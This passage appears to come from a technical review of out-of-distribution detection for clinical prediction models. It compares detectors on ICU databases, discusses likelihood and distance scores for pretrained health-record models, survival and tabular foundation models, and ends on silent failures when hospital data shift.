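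The benchmark has two kinds of test. In a far-OOD test, one whole database is ID and the other is OOD. In a near-OOD test, the researchers split a single database by an attribute such as age or gender. The names follow image research and reflect the researchers' impression that patients from another database were easier to identify. They describe how the researchers built each test, so a near-OOD group isn't necessarily closer to the training data by any measured distance.

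The ID patients were those over 70 in the age split, Caucasian patients in the ethnicity split shown here, and patients who started in the cardiovascular ICU in the split by first care unit. The table shows AUROCs averaged over five runs. In the first two results columns, the training database comes before the arrow and the OOD database after it.

| Detector | eICU → MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV → eICU | eICU by ethnicity | eICU by age | MIMIC-IV by first care unit | MIMIC-IV by age |
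|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.611 | 0.497 | 0.318 | 0.516 |
| VAE | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.554 | 0.501 | 0.797 | 0.570 |
| PPCA | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.591 | 0.513 | 0.751 | 0.568 |
| LOF | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.560 | 0.495 | 0.735 | 0.553 |
| DUE | 0.734 | 0.982 | 0.537 | 0.495 | 0.598 | 0.516 |
| HI-VAE | 0.567 | 0.688 | 0.443 | 0.444 | 0.791 | 0.568 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.584 | 0.516 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
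| Maximum probability, plain network | 0.512 | 0.134 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Maximum probability, transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.776 | 0.534 |

Several detectors separate the two databases well, and the researchers conclude that the problem appears to be solved for far-OOD patients. The results are less convincing at a fixed threshold. When set to catch 95% of MIMIC-IV patients, PPCA trained on eICU also flags 15.5% of ordinary eICU patients, and the VAE flags 22.5%. When the databases are swapped, both flag about 0.3% or less of ordinary MIMIC-IV patients. The corresponding AUROCs, about 0.96 and 0.998, are both high, but a hospital would get very different numbers of false alarms in the two cases.

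Almost nothing worked on the age splits, where AUROCs ranged from about 0.44 to 0.57 across all 58 combinations. The gender splits were no better, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.55. These groups may overlap too much with the training data for any detector to separate them. The researchers also suggest that the variety of patients and hospitals in eICU makes near-OOD groups particularly hard to detect there.

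The split by first care unit is more informative because the detectors perform differently on it. Patients in a cardiovascular ICU have often just had heart surgery, so their vital signs could differ from those of other patients. The VAE reached 0.797, but it would still flag about 72% of in-distribution patients when set to catch 95% of out-of-distribution patients.

The flow ranked the two groups the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.318, probably because of how it fitted this particular table. A low spread among the OOD patients could also cause this, but it should then have made PPCA fail too, and PPCA reached an AUROC of 0.751.

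Among the post-hoc detectors, those that measure distance inside the network did best on the far-OOD tests. With a ResNet, the Mahalanobis distance reached AUROCs of 0.969 and 0.997, and distance to the nearest training patients reached 0.912 and 0.930. A modified Mahalanobis score designed for near-OOD data did poorly even on near-OOD data. It scored 0.626 on the first-care-unit split, compared with 0.740 for the ordinary version, and was also worse on the other three splits in the table.

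A network that predicts death more accurately does not necessarily detect unfamiliar patients better. The transformer predicted mortality better than the ResNet on both eICU (AUROC 0.891 against 0.879) and MIMIC-IV (0.801 against 0.773). Yet the Mahalanobis distance inside the transformer reached only 0.841 and 0.942 on the far-OOD tests. A hospital should therefore compare detectors separately rather than assume that its best prediction model also gives the best novelty score.

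*Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the benchmark, reaches the same general conclusion three years later. It concludes that the methods it tested can detect obvious cases but struggle with subtler shifts.

### Does the type of data explain the differences?

Zadorozhny and colleagues give three likely reasons why the flow and the VAE performed consistently well on the Amsterdam dataset. Fewer than 10% of the features were categorical, the features may interact in ways that PPCA, a linear model, cannot represent, and the large number of rows makes LOF less efficient. The first reason makes sense in theory, because flows are designed for continuous data, but the study does not test it in isolation.

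Even the share of categorical data, which the study gives as less than 10%, is unclear. The study lists 7 categorical columns out of 56, or 12.5%, but those columns represent only four variables. Sex takes up two columns, the strength of the cough reflex takes up three, and one column each records whether staff measured cardiac output and troponin. Counting each variable once gives 4 out of 53, or 7.5%, which may be the basis for the study's figure.

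They also prepared a second version of the table with 150 columns, 84 of them (56%) categorical. A flow that did well on the first version and badly on this one would support their explanation. They report such a failure for patients who died in the ICU and had an autopsy, and suggest that the categorical columns may be responsible.

But the appendix is inconsistent about which test used the second version. The researchers assign it to the medication test when describing the data, but to the discharge-destination test when describing the OOD groups and in a figure caption. If the medication test used the second version, the flow achieved its AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 on a table made up mostly of categories, which would be strong evidence against the explanation. The patient numbers don't settle the question, because the criteria removed only 582 patients from the second version (18,064 minus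 17,482), fewer than the 711 in the discharge-destination groups or the 774 who received norepinephrine.

Suppose that the discharge-destination test did use the second version. The evidence then comes from the four patients who had an autopsy. For each of them, one can calculate the share of ID patients with a lower novelty score, and the AUROC is the average of the four shares. If a detector merely guesses, each share is roughly equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1/√12 = 0.289. The average of four such numbers has a standard deviation of

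0.289 / √4 ≈ 0.14.

With only four out-of-distribution patients, a detector that ranks patients at random would have an AUROC below 0.36 or above 0.64 about a third of the time. A good detector could also score poorly by chance, because moving one of the four patients from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.25.

The benchmark offers a rough check on whether having few categorical columns is enough for a flow to do well. The two databases share nine measured variables, so with six statistics in seven time windows, the far-OOD tests use 378 numerical columns plus age and gender, and only gender is categorical. The near-OOD tests on MIMIC-IV can also use admission type and first care unit, but even if each category had its own column, most columns would still be numerical. If a low share of categorical columns were enough, the flow should have done better here than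 in Amsterdam, but it failed on the first-care-unit split.

This means that something other than categories can make a flow fail on an almost entirely numerical table. A high share of categories might still cause additional problems, as the examples with rare codes and numbered departments suggest.

HI-VAE's poor results are also inconclusive. Nazabal and colleagues designed it for data with categorical variables and missing values, but the benchmark tables have almost none of the former and none of the latter. Its results also varied widely between runs. On the first-care-unit split, its average AUROC of 0.791 was close to the best, but the standard deviation was 0.134. At the threshold that detects 95% of OOD patients, it flagged an average of 44.5% of ID patients, far fewer than the VAE, but with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

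### Other explanations

The number of patients available for each column fits the flow's results better than the share of categories does. A flow has to learn a distribution over all columns at once without compressing them, which takes many examples. The table compares the tests in which at least some detectors did clearly better than guessing:

| Test | Eligible rows | Columns | Rows per column | Categorical columns | Flow's AUROC |
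|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, COVID-19 | 40,923 | 56 | 731 | 7 | Above 0.90 |
| Amsterdam, days before discharge | 15,695 | 56 | 280 | 7 | Nearly perfect at 4 to 5 days |
| eICU → MIMIC-IV | 54,826 | About 380 | 144 | 1 | 1.000 |
| MIMIC-IV → eICU | 18,180 | About 380 | 48 | 1 | 0.874 |
| MIMIC-IV by first care unit | Fewer than 18,180 | About 380 | Below 48 | Up to 3 | 0.318 |

The flow did very well in the first three tests, did less well with 48 rows per column, and failed with fewer. Its results also became less stable, as one would expect from a model with too little data. With eICU as the training database, the reported AUROC was 1.000 in all five runs. With MIMIC-IV, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.075, and the share of ID patients flagged at 95% detection averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

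Caution is needed because there are only five tests, and they differ in their OOD groups as well as their tables. The Amsterdam rows include several days from the same patients, so they contain less independent information than 40,923 rows from different patients would. Many benchmark columns are near duplicates, so the effective number of columns is smaller than the actual number. Too little data would also explain random results more easily than a consistent reversal like the one on the first-care-unit split.

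The second Amsterdam table doesn't help separate the explanations, because it differs from the first in both the share of categories and the amount of data per column (about 117 rows per column, compared with 280). If the flow did get worse, either change could be responsible.

The datasets also differ in how many hospitals they cover, but that alone cannot explain the flow's results. The Amsterdam data and MIMIC-IV each come from one hospital, and the flow did well on one and badly on the other. It did best with eICU, which covers up to 208 hospitals. Variety in the training data may matter more for confidence scores. With a plain network, maximum probability reached 0.512 after training on eICU but only 0.134 after training on MIMIC-IV. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the greater variety in eICU reduces overconfidence.

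How the data were prepared may also have affected the ranking. The Amsterdam table has one row per day and mostly 24-hour averages, while the benchmark has one row per patient and includes extremes, skewness and the number of measurements. These measurement counts make up one sixth of the benchmark's measured columns, and a flow could exploit even a small difference in how two databases record vital signs. This might be why the flow separated eICU from MIMIC-IV with a perfect AUROC in every run. That result suggests that some feature of the records cleanly divides the two databases, and the feature could have more to do with the software than with the patients.

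Removing incomplete records also changes the task. If a detector treats a filled-in missing value as a real average measurement, that error can't occur in the benchmark, so the results may not carry over to a ward where many patients lack at least one measurement. The patients who remain in the dataset are also the ones staff monitored closely, which may make the ID and OOD groups more similar.

Finally, a detector's task depends on whether its inputs include the variable that defines the OOD group. Suppose researchers train a detector only on women and test it on men. The detector could recognise every man from the gender column alone, but if the researchers remove that column, it has to infer gender from vital signs and blood values.

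Azizmalayeri and colleagues list gender, age and first care unit among their variables but do not say in the paper whether they removed the one used for each split. The near-random results on age suggest that they did, because a 40-year-old would lie far outside a training set of people over 70. The gender results are harder to interpret, because the detectors might have missed the difference even if the gender column was included. In a training set of women, that column is constant, and common software leaves a constant column unscaled. A man would then differ from the training data by 1 in that column, which adds 1 to a squared distance that is typically about 380 with so many columns.

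To test how categorical columns affect the detectors, researchers could convert 0%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the numerical columns into categories, for example by replacing creatinine values with "low", "normal" and "high", and retrain every detector each time. They would need to keep the patients, the number of columns and the OOD groups fixed. Coarser values also carry less information, so researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with the same coarse values treated as ordered numbers. Any difference between the two experiments would come from how the detectors handle categories.

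Neither hospital study does this. General research on tabular data is useful, but its comparisons were designed to answer other questions. *Anomaly detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* tests a method for categorical data on eight public datasets, including bank customers and census records. The method needs to know how many values each category can take, so the researchers could not use datasets whose categories had already been converted into yes/no columns. *MacrOData*, a benchmark suite for outlier detection in tables, includes 800 artificial datasets with varied distributions and kinds of outlier. Artificial data would make it easier to change one property at a time, but a detector that does well on it would still need testing on hospital records.

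### Choosing a detector for one hospital

Since neither study identifies a detector that is best everywhere, a hospital has to run its own comparison. Zadorozhny and colleagues propose guidelines for doing this, and the benchmark adds some detectors to compare. Suppose a hospital already has a model that predicts death or readmission after patients leave the ICU, and wants to flag patients the model wasn't built for.

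The data team should first describe the table the detector uses, after filling gaps and encoding categories. The most relevant facts are the number of patients and columns, how many columns are categorical, how many values were missing, and how many patients had the outcome. Columns in which nearly everybody has the same value also deserve attention, because a rare code or a rarely measured variable can dominate a novelty score.

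This description helps narrow down the candidates. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend density-based detectors and advise against those based on the prediction model's confidence. Given the benchmark results, the Mahalanobis distance inside the prediction model is also worth including. A flow is a reasonable candidate if the table has many patients per column and few categories. If it has many codes and missing values, the team could add a mixed-type model such as HI-VAE and train it several times, because its benchmark results were unstable.

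PPCA is a good baseline. It was the only one of the 58 combinations to come within 0.05 of the best AUROC in all six benchmark tests in the table. This does not make it the best choice in general, because the margins are narrow and in some tests even the best result was little better than guessing. On confirmed COVID-19 patients in Amsterdam, the flow clearly outperformed it. But PPCA has few settings and runs quickly, so a complicated detector is hard to justify unless it beats PPCA on the hospital's own tests.

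The next step is to build groups of patients known to be OOD. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend including patients who fail a static criterion, patients who fail a dynamic one, and patients with a disease that is new or rare in the training data.

The easiest patients to test on are those the developers excluded from the training data, because the team can train each detector once and score all the excluded groups with it. If a group of interest is too small or was never excluded, the team can withhold similar patients from the training data, but then it has to retrain the detectors for each withheld group. For instance, to imitate a new infection, it could remove all patients with influenza, train on the rest and check how the detectors score the influenza patients.

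AUROC is less precise when the OOD group is small. By the same calculation as for the four autopsy patients, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.29/√n for n OOD patients, as long as there are many more ID patients. This is 0.04 for 57 patients, the size of the enoximone group, and 0.025 for 130. A difference of 0.02 between two detectors on a group of this size is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

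Researchers can also use a group to test whether a detector's scores change in an expected order. The Amsterdam team compared patients on the first, a middle and the last day of ventilation, using only patients who had spent at least three days on a ventilator. The novelty score should usually fall as a patient recovers and comes closer to meeting the model's criteria. If the scores stay flat or rise instead, the detector has a problem that a single AUROC might not show.

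The team should run each test twice, once with the columns that show who belongs to the group and once without them. For ventilated patients, these columns would include breath volume and inhaled oxygen. If the AUROC falls sharply without them, the detector was relying on a few obvious entries. That may be acceptable if those entries will always be available, but a simple rule based on the same columns would then be enough and take less effort.

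Zadorozhny and colleagues leave open how to combine the results of different tests. A simple average is risky because it gives every group equal weight, however often the hospital expects to see such patients. It can also hide a serious failure, such as the flow's score of 0.318 on patients from other care units. A safer approach is to reject any detector that does clearly worse than guessing on a reasonably large group, then compare the rest on the groups that matter most to the hospital. If the hospital tries many detectors and settings, it should set aside at least one group for a final check, because the best of dozens of candidates may be ahead partly by chance.

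All these tests depend on someone choosing the right groups in advance, and the next unfamiliar disease may not resemble any of the groups chosen. Including several different kinds of group reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

AUROC also does not show why a detector flags a patient. With an autoencoder, the team can look at the columns with the largest reconstruction errors. To compare different detectors, Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend SHAP values, which divide a score among the columns. Roughly, SHAP adds each of a patient's values to different combinations of the other columns and averages the resulting changes in the novelty score. If a score is 12 points above average, SHAP might assign 7 points to lactate, 4 to blood pressure and 1 to everything else.

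They suggest using these values in two ways. In the first, they split the data by a single column that remains among the inputs, such as heart rate. They train the detectors on patients with a low heart rate, score those with a high one and add up the importance that SHAP gives to heart rate. A detector that flags these patients because of an unrelated column has not found the difference that defines the group. In the second, they train the detectors on ordinary ID patients and ask clinicians to examine the held-out patients with the highest scores. The clinicians can judge whether the influential values are medically unusual and whether each patient belongs in the ID group. A rare but genuine combination of blood values could mean that the training data need more patients of that kind.

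Correlated columns make SHAP values harder to interpret. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure usually fall together, so SHAP may divide the importance between them and make each look less influential than blood pressure as a whole. The team can add up the values for related columns and compare the totals. It should also check whether the prediction model uses the columns that cause most flags, the concern raised in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*.

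Running time matters most when clinicians want an explanation with each flag. Zadorozhny and colleagues measured the processor time for one patient:

| Detector | Novelty score | SHAP explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.0006 s | 1.8 s |
| PPCA | 0.0016 s | 1.8 s |
| LOF | 0.0041 s | 68.1 s |
| DUE | 0.0293 s | 45.7 s |
| Flow | 0.0781 s | 24.0 s |
| VAE | 0.1367 s | 34.2 s |

All six detectors compute a score fast enough for bedside use. The paper describes the autoencoder and PPCA as almost 30 times faster than the others, but the ratio for explanations ranges from about 14 for the flow to 39 for LOF, and LOF takes less than three times as long as PPCA to compute a score. The explanation times are rough estimates because they come from only five patients, and they would change with a different table or computer.

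Producing an explanation for every patient in a 40-bed ICU each morning would take the autoencoder a little over a minute of processor time and LOF about 45 minutes. If the hospital wanted explanations only for flagged patients, and 10% were flagged, LOF would take less than five minutes. The delay would then matter mainly to a doctor waiting at the screen to decide whether a patient can leave the ICU.

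## Event histories, survival outcomes and pretrained models

Every detector tested so far scores a row of fixed length. The row for the man with pneumonia contains his highest heart rate and temperature in each time window, but it doesn't show which rose first. Newer prediction models process a stay as a sequence of events and can be pretrained on another hospital's records, so they require different novelty scores.

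### From a row to a sequence

In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) turn each stay into a list of tokens, whole numbers that stand for items in a fixed vocabulary. The list opens with the patient's race, ethnicity, sex, age group and type of admission, followed by events in chronological order. A laboratory result takes up two tokens, one for the type of test and one for the result's decile among the training values. These tokens enter the list when the result becomes available, not when a nurse draws the blood. The researchers leave out the diagnosis codes for the stay because they come too late.

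This format avoids two problems that affect rows. A test that nobody ordered leaves no token, so there is no gap to fill with an average value. A creatinine value also falls in the same decile on a raw scale as on a log scale. But deciles hide extreme values. A temperature mistyped as 375 falls in the same top decile as an ordinary fever, so a detector that uses only the tokens can't find the error.

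The tokens preserve the order of events but not the time between them. *FlatASCEND* (2026) models those intervals. About half of the events in its data share an encounter with the previous event, so their interval is exactly zero. A skewed continuous distribution describes the remaining intervals. The continuous distribution brings back the problem of units, because a history with many separate encounters would look more novel if time were measured in minutes rather than hours.

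### The probability of a history

A sequence model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes how this produces a risk estimate: the model generates many possible continuations of a patient's record, and the estimate is the share in which the event of interest, such as death, occurs before the end of the period. The same model also assigns a probability to the history so far. For tokens z₁, …, z_T,

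p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) · … · p(z_T | z₁, …, z_{T−1}).

The obvious novelty score is −log p(z), the sum of the surprise, −log p, of each token. But every factor is below 1, so long histories tend to have low probabilities. *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (2023) rejects the total for this reason and uses perplexity, which depends on the average surprise per token. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, uses the average itself:

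S(z) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(z_t | z₁, …, z_{t−1}).

Neither score is reliable for hospital stays. Suppose one patient is recovering normally from heart surgery in the ICU and has 200 tokens. The model gave a probability of 0.9 to 160 of them, mostly routine vital signs, and 0.2 to the other 40. Another patient, on an ordinary ward, has only 20 tokens. Two of these had a probability of 0.001 because he received a drug that such patients almost never get and then had a very unusual blood result.

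| History | Tokens with p = 0.9 | Tokens with p = 0.2 | Tokens with p = 0.001 | Total surprise | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery patient | 160 | 40 | 0 | 81.2 | 0.41 |
| Ward patient | 16 | 2 | 2 | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Ward patient, charted more often | 116 | 2 | 2 | 29.3 | 0.24 |

The total ranks the surgery patient as more novel only because his record is longer. The average correctly ranks the ward patient higher until nurses chart his vital signs more often. The 100 extra predictable tokens lower his average below the surgery patient's, even though his record still contains the two unusual events. Averaging only the most surprising tokens would reduce this effect, but it could still give longer records higher scores because they have more chances to include a rare event.

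Repeated codes have the same effect as routine charting. A patient with diabetes may receive the same diagnosis code at every visit, and after the first few visits a model can predict it almost perfectly. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (*Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, 2025) warn that these repeats inflate measures of a model's accuracy unless researchers separate new diagnoses from old ones. Repeated codes would also make a patient with many chronic illnesses look more familiar to a detector that averages surprise.

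Evidence from language models confirms that averaging does not solve the problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), a summarisation model had lower perplexity on news articles from a different collection than on articles like those it was trained on. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes similar failures in image models to the complexity of the input.

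One remedy is to compare the model's likelihood with that of a background model that has learned only routine patterns. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains the background model on randomly altered copies of the training sequences. On genomic sequences, the ratio of the two likelihoods reached an AUROC of 0.755. The ratio also depended less than the original likelihood on the share of the DNA letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether a sequence is unfamiliar.

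Suppose the background model in the example assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 to the three kinds of token. The novelty score is the sum of ln(background probability / model probability). Routine tokens contribute zero, so the surgery patient scores −27.7 and the ward patient scores 3.2, however often nurses chart his vital signs.

The likelihood ratio can also remove useful evidence. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) recommends likelihood ratios for text, but found that plain likelihood sometimes detected spam better. Spam often contains deliberate misspellings, which are improbable under the background model too. Similarly, if a software fault scrambled a patient's events, both models might assign the record a low likelihood, and the ratio might miss the fault.

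### Distance inside a pretrained model

Burkhart and colleagues applied a detector to a pretrained model's internal representation of the patient instead of using likelihoods. They trained a billion-parameter model to predict the next token in MIMIC-IV records. For each adult who stayed at least 24 hours, they fed the model the first day's events and extracted its representation of that history, a list of numbers. They then fitted an isolation forest to these representations.

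An isolation forest consists of many trees, here 100, that divide the data at random. At each step, a tree picks one of the numbers in the representation and a random cut-off. A patient far from the others usually ends up alone after a few cuts, while one in a dense group takes many. If h̄(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate patient x, the novelty score is

s(x) = 2^(−h̄(x)/c),

where c depends on the size of the dataset. With c = 10, a patient isolated after 5 cuts on average scores 0.71, and one who takes 20 cuts scores 0.25.

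The researchers applied the forest to held-out MIMIC patients and to patients from the University of Chicago Medical Center. It flagged 7,811 of 90,240 MIMIC stays (9%) and 26,074 of 53,991 Chicago stays (48%). The MIMIC data came from 2008 to 2019 and the Chicago data from March 2020 to March 2022, so the groups differed in period and exposure to the COVID-19 pandemic as well as in hospital.

In MIMIC, the forest mainly flagged patients who needed intensive care. Of the flagged patients, 87% had been in an ICU during the first day, compared with 8% of the others, and 10.7% died in hospital, compared with 1.4%. These figures imply that it flagged about half of all patients who entered the ICU on the first day and about two fifths of those who later died. All these patients came from the hospital that supplied the training data.

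In both test sets, 14% of patients entered the ICU on the first day, so severe illness can't explain why the forest flagged so many more patients in Chicago. But first-day records averaged 405 tokens in Chicago and 97 in MIMIC, so the forest may have responded largely to how much each hospital recorded. Length was not the only factor, since the Chicago patients it didn't flag still averaged 352 tokens.

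The flag also said little about where predictions would fail. Burkhart and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the representations of MIMIC patients and measured how well they ranked patients in each group by AUROC:

| Outcome | MIMIC, not flagged | MIMIC, flagged | Chicago, not flagged | Chicago, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.877 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.874 |
| Stay of at least 7 days | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.652 | 0.651 |
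| ICU admission after the first day | 0.791 | 0.884 | 0.556 | 0.507 |
| Ventilation after the first day | 0.837 | 0.832 | 0.615 | 0.610 |

Three of the four predictions were much worse in Chicago, for both flagged and unflagged patients. A hospital that withheld predictions for flagged patients would still have used a nearly useless ICU model for the rest. Predictions of death carried over well, even for flagged patients. The researchers suggest that ICU admission and ventilation depend more than death does on local policies and the number of free beds. AUROC doesn't show whether the predicted risks were too high or too low, so the flag could still be related to such errors.

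The researchers first trained the whole model to predict each outcome in MIMIC, then trained it further on 6,997 Chicago stays, which helped more than flagging could have. This raised the AUROC in Chicago from 0.615 to 0.766 for ICU admission and from 0.675 to 0.808 for ventilation. It slightly lowered the AUROC for death and long stays, perhaps because the additional patients all came from the first weeks of the pandemic.

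*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) calls such losses between hospitals routine. It proposes comparing hospitals by groups of similar patients and adapting the model only for groups that both hospitals have. It is still unclear how much the groups must overlap for this to be better than training a new model.

### When the outcome is a number or a survival time

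The simplest post-hoc scores need class probabilities, which many clinical models don't produce. For example, a model that predicts a hospital stay of 6 days gives no probability to use as its confidence. One adaptation scores each patient by the distance between the predicted outcome and the average outcome in the training data. If the average stay is 6 days, an ordinary patient with a predicted stay of 14 days scores 8, while an unfamiliar patient with a predicted stay of 6 days scores 0.

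Survival models predict when an event will happen. Some divide the follow-up into intervals and estimate the hazard in each one, which is the chance that the event happens in that interval if it has not happened earlier:

h(t | x) = P(T = t | x) / P(T ≥ t | x).

Researchers can apply classification scores to the raw outputs of survival models, but the results can be misleading. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CURE-OOD* on CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer, using differences in scanner settings to define the OOD groups. In a classifier, a large output usually means strong evidence for a class. In their survival model, outputs tended to be strongly negative for familiar patients and closer to zero for unfamiliar ones, so some scores ranked the familiar patients as more novel. For overall survival, the energy score, which is based on the raw outputs, had an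 average AUROC of 0.41, and maximum probability had 0.50.

Their alternative, HazardDev, adds up the differences between a patient's hazards and the average hazards in the training data:

HazardDev(x) = Σ [h(t | x) − h̄(t)].

It reached an average AUROC of 0.59 on the same task. Because the differences keep their sign, a patient with unusually low hazards gets a very low novelty score, so HazardDev largely measures predicted risk. Each test used only 100 ID and 100 OOD scans, so the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. The explanation for the reversed scores concerns the survival model's output, so it should also apply to structured records, though the effect may differ in size.

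### Measuring distance only where it affects the prediction

*General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* introduces OutPro, a method for tables that does not use the predicted value at all. It starts from a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained to predict the outcome. Each tree consists of rules such as "age above 70, creatinine above 2 and heart rate below 100". OutPro uses these rules in three steps:

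1. It removes one condition from a rule and checks whether the patients who now satisfy the rule have different outcomes. If removing the creatinine condition consistently changes the outcomes, creatinine belongs to the set S of important variables and gets a large weight.
2. It takes the rules that the new patient satisfies, removes the condition on each important variable in turn, and counts how often each training patient satisfies what remains. The K patients who appear most often, and across the widest range of variables, become the reference group.
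3. The novelty score is the average distance from the new patient to that group, measured only on the important variables: d(x) = (1/K) · Σ D_S(x, z).

In the second step, OutPro ranks training patients by the score n × Σ p_s(1 − p_s), where n is the number of times a patient appears and p_s is the share of those appearances that came from removing the condition on variable s. A patient who appears once for each of three variables scores 3 × 2/3 = 2, while one who appears once for each of two variables scores 2 × 1/2 = 1.

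The main benchmark used 61 public regression tables with 10 to 124 variables and three kinds of artificial anomaly. OutPro ranked best when the anomalies changed the relations between variables or lay outside the observed range. When they only distorted the tails of individual variables within that range, older methods such as isolation forests and one-class support vector machines did better. On five gene-expression datasets with 78 to 240 patients each, OutPro again ranked best when the relations between variables changed, but the other results were more mixed. The researchers converted the survival times in those datasets into predicted mortality scores to compare OutPro with regression methods.

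The benchmark favours OutPro because the researchers altered only the tenth of the variables that best predicted the outcome. A comparison of five versions of the method also suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing the right variables. The table shows average ranks, where lower is better:

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Full OutPro | 1.84 |
| Ordinary nearest neighbours on the important variables | 2.33 |
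| Ordinary nearest neighbours on all variables | 4.19 |

Ordinary nearest neighbours on the important variables even beat full OutPro when the relations between variables changed.

Ignoring unimportant variables is risky if the training data cover a narrow range of patients. Suppose a table records whether each patient is ventilated, but none of the training patients are. A forest can't learn anything from a column that never varies, so OutPro would ignore the clearest sign that a ventilated patient is out of distribution.

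The clinical example covers 6,142 patients who had surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. The researchers held out patients who had deep tumours, cancer in their lymph nodes, and at least a set number of nodes removed. As they raised this minimum from 0 to 30, the held-out patients' novelty scores fell. For patients with cancer in seven or more nodes, the average score dropped below the 95th percentile only when the minimum reached about 30. The researchers conclude that surgeons should remove about 30 nodes when they suspect a deep tumour, which agrees with earlier survival analyses.

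The novelty scores add little support for that advice. Each time the minimum rises, the training data gains patients with the same stage of cancer but fewer nodes removed. The patients still held out then have closer matches in it, so their scores could fall even if removing more nodes had no effect on survival.

### Models that receive the training table with each query

Tabular foundation models are pretrained on very large numbers of tables, many of them artificial, so they don't need training on a hospital's own data. To make a prediction, a model such as TabPFN takes a set of labelled patients (the context) and the new patient, and returns a probability without changing its parameters.

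Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, built OUTFORMER, which uses this approach for outlier detection. They trained it on artificial tables with known outliers. Given a new table of ordinary cases as context, it can score further cases immediately, so nobody has to choose or tune a detector. On the general benchmark ADBench, it had the best average rank of twelve methods, 4.02, compared with 5.05 for nearest neighbours. Ding and colleagues describe its lead over all the other methods as significant, but they report p-values of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.12 for the three closest competitors.

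Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, found that random splits can make detectors look better than they are when a table has several rows per person. Some of a person's rows go into the context and others into the test set, so the ID test rows resemble rows in the context. When the researchers replaced those test rows with rows from new people or other new sources on six tables, the AUROC of all eight detectors they tested fell by 5 to 16 percentage points. Hospital data with one row per day carry the same risk. Burkhart and colleagues avoided it by keeping all of a patient's stays in the same split.

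A simplified model shows why confidence might depend on familiarity. Suppose the model predicts survival by averaging the context patients' outcomes, weighted by their similarity to the new patient, along with one imaginary patient who has a weight of 1 and a 50% chance of survival. If nine survivors each have a weight of 1, the predicted chance of survival is (0.5 + 9) / 10 = 95%. If the new patient is so different that each survivor's weight is 0.01, the prediction falls to (0.5 + 0.09) / 1.09 = 54%. Unlike a ReLU network, this model becomes less confident far from the data. But real models did not always do so, and on three tables, including one on dementia, TabPFN was more confident about rows far from the context.

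Wu and colleagues propose CCD, which removes groups of rows from the context one at a time and scores them as if they were new, to estimate how high ordinary new rows usually score. It then compares three distances and the model's confidence with those scores and combines the results. CCD gives confidence less weight if the model makes confident predictions for few of the removed rows. Across 14 tables, CCD reached an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.742 for nearest neighbours, 0.682 for OUTFORMER and 0.566 for TabPFN's maximum probability. An unsupervised version of TabPFN reached 0.749, and CCD's lead over it was not statistically significant.

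The tables include medical data, such as the dementia table and one on cardiotocography, which monitors a baby's heart rate before birth, but Wu and colleagues name no cohort of hospital records. Their task also differs from mortality prediction. They define OOD rows as those from a class missing from the context and require at least three classes, whereas a mortality model has only two and was trained on both. The idea of removing groups may be the most useful part for a hospital. With eICU data, researchers could remove one hospital at a time to learn how ordinary patients from a new hospital usually score. They would need fewer columns than the 588 in the existing table, because the version of TabPFN in the main tests has a stated limit of 500.

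## Silent failure when clinical data shift

Holding out one hospital at a time from the eICU database would show how unfamiliar a new hospital's patients usually look, but not how well a model predicts for them. A model can lose accuracy even on patients who look familiar. This failure is silent if no error message, confidence value or routine check reveals it while clinicians are using the model's scores.

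### How a failure stays unnoticed

A model that receives faulty inputs still returns an ordinary-looking score. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a research model that predicted death in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital switched its data management software from CareVue to MetaVision, because MetaVision recorded the same measurements slightly differently. The model worked with both systems after the researchers changed how they prepared its inputs.

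Suppose new software stores lactate, a marker of poor circulation, under a new name, while the model's data feed still uses the old one. Every patient's lactate is then missing, and the usual preprocessing fills in the average. The model might predict a 12% risk of death for a man in shock instead of 40%. A prediction of 12% doesn't look wrong, and the average lactate value may even lower his novelty score.

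Faults in clinical data can go unnoticed for months. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts. One had worked in an IT department where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Most of the experts could describe specific failures of prediction models, nearly all of which had come to light by chance or through improvised checks.

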